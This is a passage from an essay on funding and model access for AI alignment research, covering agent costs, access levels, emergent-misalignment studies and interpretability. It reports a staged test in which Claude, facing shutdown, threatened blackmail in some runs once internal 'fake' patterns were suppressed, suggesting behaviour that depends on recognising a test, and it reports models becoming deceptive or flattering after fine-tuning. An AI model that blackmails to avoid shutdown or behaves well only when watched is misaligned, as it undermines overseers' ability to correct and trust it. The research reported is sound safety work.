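Automation works here because a computer can score the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such a score, and that both people and agents could miss systematic errors in it. Developers might then feel confident about an unsafe model even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. Irving co-wrote the paper, although Resolution plans to rely heavily on automated research. A computer can check the proofs he hopes to automate, but it can't check whether a theorem describes the system that a developer plans to release.

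### What a fund should buy

Agents change how much work a grant can buy because more demand for them doesn't immediately raise their price. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 per agent-hour on computing and model fees combined. At that rate, a £450,000 grant would buy about 27,000 agent-hours, compared with about 4,000 hours from a person paid $150 an hour. An agent-hour is not worth a human hour on every task, but the difference is large enough to matter on work with a reliable score.

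A small team with a computing budget could also start within two weeks without recruiting anyone, so short grants would be less of a handicap. Romer made a related point about laboratory equipment. If a government wants researchers to use more of an input whose supply can expand, subsidising that input directly costs less than subsidising all research spending, most of which goes on salaries.

For some problems, researchers are still scarcer than computing power. The main experiments in the August study used short training runs on small models that anyone can download, so a university could repeat them. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment slower and more expensive. Only Anthropic could provide the unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Cloud credits can't buy that kind of access, although a developer could grant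 it to selected outsiders.

Cheap agents also weaken the case for public grants on well-measured problems, since a developer can run the same search on its own models. Salaries are better spent on work that agents cannot yet do reliably. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint to become the design of good tests, which requires people who understand both the models and how a test can mislead. The economists and theorists in the Alignment Project's first round may be well placed to do this, if their grants leave enough money for computing.

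Applicants to the Alignment Project have to estimate their computing needs before they start. A team that budgets for two postdocs might find three months in that it would achieve more with one postdoc and several thousand hours of AI agent time. Letting grantees move money from salaries to computing during a project would cost the fund nothing extra, and the fund could learn from their requests whether they were short of staff or computing.

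## Which questions can be studied without access to frontier models

A grant can pay for researchers and computing power, but researchers need the developer's permission to examine a closed model. How much this limits publicly funded research depends on the question. A mathematician can prove a theorem about oversight without access to a model, but a researcher studying why Claude flatters its users may need records that only Anthropic holds.

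### Six levels of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five kinds: prompting a model, training it further, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms from software testing. A tester with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and gradients (measures of how much a small change in one number would change the result). Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

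The table combines these schemes and adds open-weight models, which are the main substitute for closed ones in outside research.

| Level | What the researcher can do | Alignment questions it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Prove theorems, build theories, study how people judge arguments | Could an oversight method work in principle? | Whether real models fit the theory |
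| Open weights | Run, retrain and look inside a somewhat less capable model | How does training change behaviour? Where does a model represent an idea? | Whether closed frontier models are the same |
| Prompts through a paid interface | Send text to a frontier model and read its answers | How often does it deceive or flatter people in a test? | Why it does so |
| Fine-tuning through that interface | Upload training examples and test the retrained model | Does narrow training have wider effects? | What changed inside the model, and when |
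| A closed model's activations and parameters | Read and alter its internal computation | Does it recognise a test? Does a particular internal pattern cause a behaviour? | Which part of its training produced the pattern |
| Training process, data and usage records | Compare stages of training, trace behaviour to data, study real conversations | What caused a behaviour, and how common is it among real users? | Mostly what the developer never recorded |

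No level of access is best in every respect. Someone who downloads a model can examine its internals, which the paid interface to a closed model does not allow, but the downloaded model is less capable and usually comes without its training data. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the training data for its OLMo models, along with intermediate versions. Anyone who trains a small model from scratch has complete access to it.

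Evaluating frontier models also takes time and information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access for such evaluators. The deepest gives them a model's internals and comprehensive information about it, and the paper matches this level to what the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls "more innovative" processes. Such access is therefore unusual even for official testers, who have a stronger claim to it than a grant-funded university group.

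Bucknall and Trager also counted how researchers had reached the models in 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023.

| Researchers | Their own organisation's model | Paid interface | Open model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (37 papers) | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities (18) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Joint teams (10) | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sample probably overstates the share of company research, because it began with publications from five AI companies and research groups and then added papers that cited them. Still, none of its 19 alignment papers used a paid interface. Eleven used the researchers' own models and eight used open ones. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved further training of a model, which is much easier with access to its parameters.

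A count of published papers leaves out the projects that researchers gave up, so Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said that access to models could decide whether a project went ahead. One said that their laboratory had passed over entire projects for this reason.

### A proof that needed no model

Debate theory shows how far a researcher can get without any model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out to stop dishonest debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. Their method has four steps:

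1. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left.

In earlier versions of debate, Bob had to choose which claim to attack, so he lost if he couldn't find the flaw. Here he can give low probabilities to claims he doubts, and Alice has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

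The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can always win if she can break her argument into solvable pieces and the argument is stable. It also shows that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can win on average when she is dishonest.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on its conclusion. Suppose the conclusion requires 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim is 99% likely rather than certain, the conclusion is only 37% likely, so the argument is unstable. An argument that needed any 60 of the 100 claims to be true would be almost unaffected. Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct, so the method rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

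An early version of the paper's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and corrected the error, and all three are now co-authors. The error was purely mathematical, so anyone with the right training could have found it by reading the paper. A grant can support this kind of work without a developer's cooperation.

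The theorem doesn't show that this method would produce honest models. Training might not lead the debaters to the strategies in the proof, and arguments about important questions might rarely be stable. A university could begin to test both points on open-weight models. Earlier experiments with simpler kinds of debate, which used language models as both debaters and judges, gave some encouraging results on standard question sets. Only a developer can find out whether the method works in a full-scale training run.

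### Emergent misalignment, from closed models to open ones

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also behaves badly on unrelated subjects, by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They needed a closed model for this, but not access to its internals.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with 5,400 examples per copy. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Comparing the two copies' scores separates the effect of the insecure code from any damage that further training on code would do anyway.

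GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only two lost a significant amount of alignment in both of two training runs.

| Open model | Parameters | Points lost in first run | Points lost in second run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Misaligned both times |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Misaligned both times |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | Misaligned once |
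| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | Misaligned once |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | Misaligned once |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | – | – | No effect |

A group that could afford only small models might have tried insecure code, seen no effect and moved on. Results from small models can even suggest the wrong trend. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Dickson on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones seemed to be less affected, although the trend was not statistically significant. Across the much wider range of sizes that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67.

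The result also depends on the training data. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training it on medical data. Outsiders with modest computers can therefore study the effect now that they know which data to use, though it was harder to discover with such computers.

Open weights then let Schreiber and Goldstein save copies of a model during training and see when the misbehaviour began. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, with no measurable misalignment. Seven runs ended in misalignment, and stopping each one at the last safe copy would have kept 93% of the task on average. This average is somewhat optimistic because Schreiber and Goldstein chose the stopping points after seeing the results, and 720 completions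 per model may be too few to detect a small effect.

They couldn't do the same with GPT-4o, because they had no access to intermediate copies, but they could change the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the model's parameters. Cutting it to 3% of the original value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. They could therefore test a remedy through the interface, but couldn't use it to find out when the misalignment appeared.

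In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zürich trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested the resulting models with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between models.

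Even this project used a closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, as one of the two judges that scored the answers. With ten answers to each item, the 104 misaligned models could produce up to 3.3 million answers. Credits for a paid API can therefore be valuable even to researchers who study only open models.

### Looking inside Claude

Some results require access to a closed model's internals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into words the model is disposed to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens at Anthropic and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

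A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers. The lens starts with the average effect of a small change in one layer's numbers on the numbers in the final layer:

J = average of (change in final layer / change in middle layer)

Gurnee and colleagues calculated J as an average over 1,000 prompts and many positions in the text, so that it captures the model's general behavior rather than its response to one sentence. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and then use the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Calculating J requires gradients and applying it requires activations, neither of which ordinary paid interfaces provide.

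The team also tested whether the words shown by the lens matter to the model's reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" partway through even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the team replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reports that in a broader test, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap.

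The most important result for alignment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) comes from a staged scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 never resorts to blackmail in this scenario, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

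A researcher who could only send prompts would have seen a perfect record and might have concluded that the model was safe. The internal evidence suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test. This evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing several patterns could disturb the model in other ways. Still, nobody could have run this experiment on Claude through the paid interface.

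The study also compared models from different stages of training. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine, "WARNING" appears in the finished model while it is still reading the message. In the earlier version, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant, the word appears only when the model begins to reply. This comparison requires a copy of the earlier version. Some open-weight developers publish both versions, so outsiders can make similar comparisons on their models.

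Outsiders adopted the method quickly. Anthropic released code for it and worked with Neuronpedia, a site for examining models' internals, on a demonstration for open models. A week later, the Hugging Face article had applied the lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On a similar question about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24. An older tool, which skips the averaging step, showed "spider" only after layer 26. By November, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) had used the lens to describe what a model's internal patterns dispose it to say.

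A university with a grant could probably have developed the Jacobian lens, since the calculation works on a model that anyone can download. The university could not have discovered that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour might depend on recognising a test, and it can't check that finding now unless Anthropic provides access.

Even with full access, the lens also has limits. It works best for ideas that fit in a single word or part of a word, and it can miss anything the model represents in a form not yet ready to be expressed in words.

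### Where the Alignment Project's topics fall

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ordered the Alignment Project's research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, which also orders them approximately by how much model access they need. The access levels below are judgements about typical projects, because AISI did not assign any. The first four rows use topics that OpenAI and AISI have named, and the last three use the projects that AISI described in detail.

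| Topic or project | Enough to begin | What deeper access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Computational complexity, information theory and cryptography | No model | Tests of whether real models meet a proof's assumptions |
| Economic and game theory | No model | Evidence of how deployed systems respond to incentives |
| Learning theory | No model, or small models that the researchers train | Measurements from full-scale training runs |
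| Cognitive science | No model, for studies of human judgement | Answers from frontier models, which are harder for people to judge |
| Bergemann and Morris on rules for deployed AI | No model | Usage records that show how systems adapt to people over time |
| Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser | Small models that the researchers train | A trial in a developer's own training process |
| LawZero's Scientist AI | Open weights, or its own training runs | A comparison with frontier models of similar capability |

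Researchers can start work on most of these topics without a developer's permission, which fits OpenAI's view that outsiders are best placed to do theoretical and exploratory work. Lack of access limits them later. Bergemann and Morris can work out how an AI system should adapt to its users, but only a developer knows how people's conversations with its models change over months. Without that knowledge, a theory that explained the wrong behaviour could go unchallenged for years.

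Silverstein and Ganguli's main constraint is probably computing power. They can examine every detail of a model they train themselves, but an optimiser that works on a small model may fail on one a thousand times larger. They would benefit more from extra chips than from access to Claude's internals.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

The case for relying on open models is stronger than it was when Bucknall and Trager held their interviews. One interviewee complained that a 20-billion-parameter open model struggled to let x and y stand for other words, which GPT-4 did easily. There was little point in using the open model to study how this ability works. Open models have since become many times larger and much more capable.

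In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about four months, although its later estimate for hacking tasks was six to seven months. If the lag stays at four months, a researcher who begins a one-year project today will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones before the project is half finished. That is a short wait for research on what happens at a given level of capability.

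A capability score measures how well a model does certain tasks, not how its developer trained it. Two models could get the same score in mathematics even if one had learned to admit uncertainty and the other to please the person asking. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, even a misalignment score did not identify how a model misbehaved, so a mathematics score is a much poorer guide to its misbehavior.

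Guessing a model's training from its behaviour is also unreliable. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who tried to explain a closed model's behaviour assuming that its developer had used RLHF. After publication, the researcher learned from several credible sources that the developer hadn't, so the explanation was irrelevant. A second team stopped comparing two OpenAI models because it could not tell whether they had the same starting point.

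Customers also use a closed model as part of a larger system, to which the developer may add instructions that users never see, filters that block some answers, and monitors that watch for misuse. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the outputs cannot study the filters separately from the model. A downloaded model doesn't include a competitor's filters or monitors, so studying it teaches researchers little about how well Anthropic or OpenAI monitors its products.

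Usage records matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model seriously misleads someone in one conversation in a million. A university that ran 10,000 realistic tests would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one case. A developer with records of 100 million conversations would have about 100 cases to study, if it could find them. An equally capable open model would not help the university, which would still need to know what people really ask.

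Some findings have carried over between models and others have not.

| Finding | First shown on | Later tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code causes wider misbehaviour | GPT-4o | 12 open models | Consistent in two, both with over 200 billion parameters |
| Giving bad training examples an acceptable reason limits the spread | GPT-4o | Claude | Worked well enough for Anthropic to adopt a version of it |
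| Models that use only some of their parameters for each word are less vulnerable to harm from fine-tuning | Small models | Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Both became misaligned |
| The Jacobian lens shows unspoken steps in reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 3 4B | Worked on a similar example |
| An AI agent's method for training a strong model with a weaker supervisor | A small experiment | A production Claude model | No gain distinguishable from noise |

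These well-documented cases are too few to estimate how often findings carry over. Methods for looking inside models may carry over more easily than claims about how models behave, since many models share a similar design but differ in their training. Both results that failed to carry over came from small experiments, which is a particular concern for grantees because they can only afford small experiments.

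Researchers can therefore use open models to invent many methods and reject the ones that fail early, but someone with access to a frontier model has to test whether a method works there. A developer can run this test cheaply if the method is promising. Getting a test run is harder when the developer would not welcome the result, for example if outside researchers suspect that a model on sale behaves well only when it recognises a test.

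### Ways to widen access

Grantees could get more access from developers and governments in several ways, which differ in the level of access and in who can withdraw it.

| Route | What it provides | Who controls it | Have Alignment Project grantees received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and cloud credits | Prompts to closed models; chips to run open ones | AISI and the companies | On offer to them, but AISI doesn't say how many received credits |
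| Isambard-AI | Computing time for open models | British public bodies | Not part of AISI's listed offer |
| US National AI Research Resource | Computing time, data and models for American researchers | National Science Foundation and partners | Not part of AISI's listed offer |
| Developers' researcher schemes | Free or cheaper prompts, sometimes early access | Each developer | Unclear |
| Access through AISI | Tests of closed models, sometimes before release | Developers and AISI | Available to AISI's staff; not part of its listed offer to grantees |
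| Embedded evaluators | A place inside a company for outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | A pledge that concerns evaluators, not grantees |

If the Alignment Project shared its £5 million of cloud credits equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. A 671-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which takes 14 chips with 96 gigabytes each. At an assumed price of £3 per chip-hour, £83,000 would keep the model running for about 12 weeks. That budget is enough for serious experiments on the largest open models, but not for training one from scratch.

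Public supercomputers could provide much more computing time. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has more than 5,000 chips, so running a model of this size would use a tiny part of it. The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot begun in 2024, could help grantees at American universities such as Stanford. Both mainly expand what researchers can do with open models or models they train themselves, and more computing time would not show them how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra.

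Bucknall and Trager mention an OpenAI programme that gives researchers cheaper access to its interface but doesn't let them see anything new. They recommend a research interface that would show the probabilities behind each word, explain how fine-tuning works, keep old versions of a model available, and offer sets of related models that differ in size or training. Stable versions matter because an outsider can't repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has changed or withdrawn. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy.

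Casper and colleagues suggest a way to provide deeper access without handing over the model. A researcher would send an experiment to the developer's computers, which would run it on the model's internals and return the results without letting the researcher copy the parameters. This access would have been enough to calculate the Jacobian lens on Claude. The developer would have to build and maintain the system, and staff would have to check that the results didn't leak anything valuable.

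Developers have legitimate security concerns. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Fine-tuning access could help someone remove safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that technical restrictions, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms could control most of these risks, as they do in other industries. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers a matrix for matching the type of access to its risks. These controls would suit a few established teams better than 60 small ones spread over eight countries.

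It also matters who selects the researchers. A developer that runs its own scheme can turn down someone likely to embarrass it or insist on seeing results before publication. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) therefore recommended a programme with an independent mediator. A body like AISI could be the mediator, since it already assesses proposals and deals with developers. The AI companies that back the Alignment Project could contribute access as well as money. OpenAI's description of the fund mentions computing resources and expert support as optional extras for projects, but not access to its models' internals.

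AISI's staff can test some models before release, but they can't easily pass this confidential access on to grantees. An AISI researcher could run a grantee's test on a closed model only if the developer's terms allowed it, and even then might be unable to share the details. AISI also reportedly gets no information about how the top models are trained, so it would have none to share.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see far more than someone using a paid interface, though how much they see depends on terms the companies set. Their main job would be to check the companies' safety claims, so they would not get a year to develop a theory of their own.

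A grantee such as a university group could develop a test on open models and give it to an embedded evaluator, who would run it on a closed model and publish a summary. The group would not need to see the model's parameters. The developer would have to agree in advance to let the evaluator run other people's tests and report the results even if they are bad.

The gap between insiders and outsiders could also grow. *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay, argues that equal access should be one of the outside safety community's top priorities for the next 6 to 12 months, partly because outsiders could then direct large amounts of AI labour towards safety. If developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, outsiders will have to wait longer both to study those models and to use them for research. The four-month lag would then understate how far behind outsiders are, because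 it compares open models only with closed models that people outside the company have been able to test.
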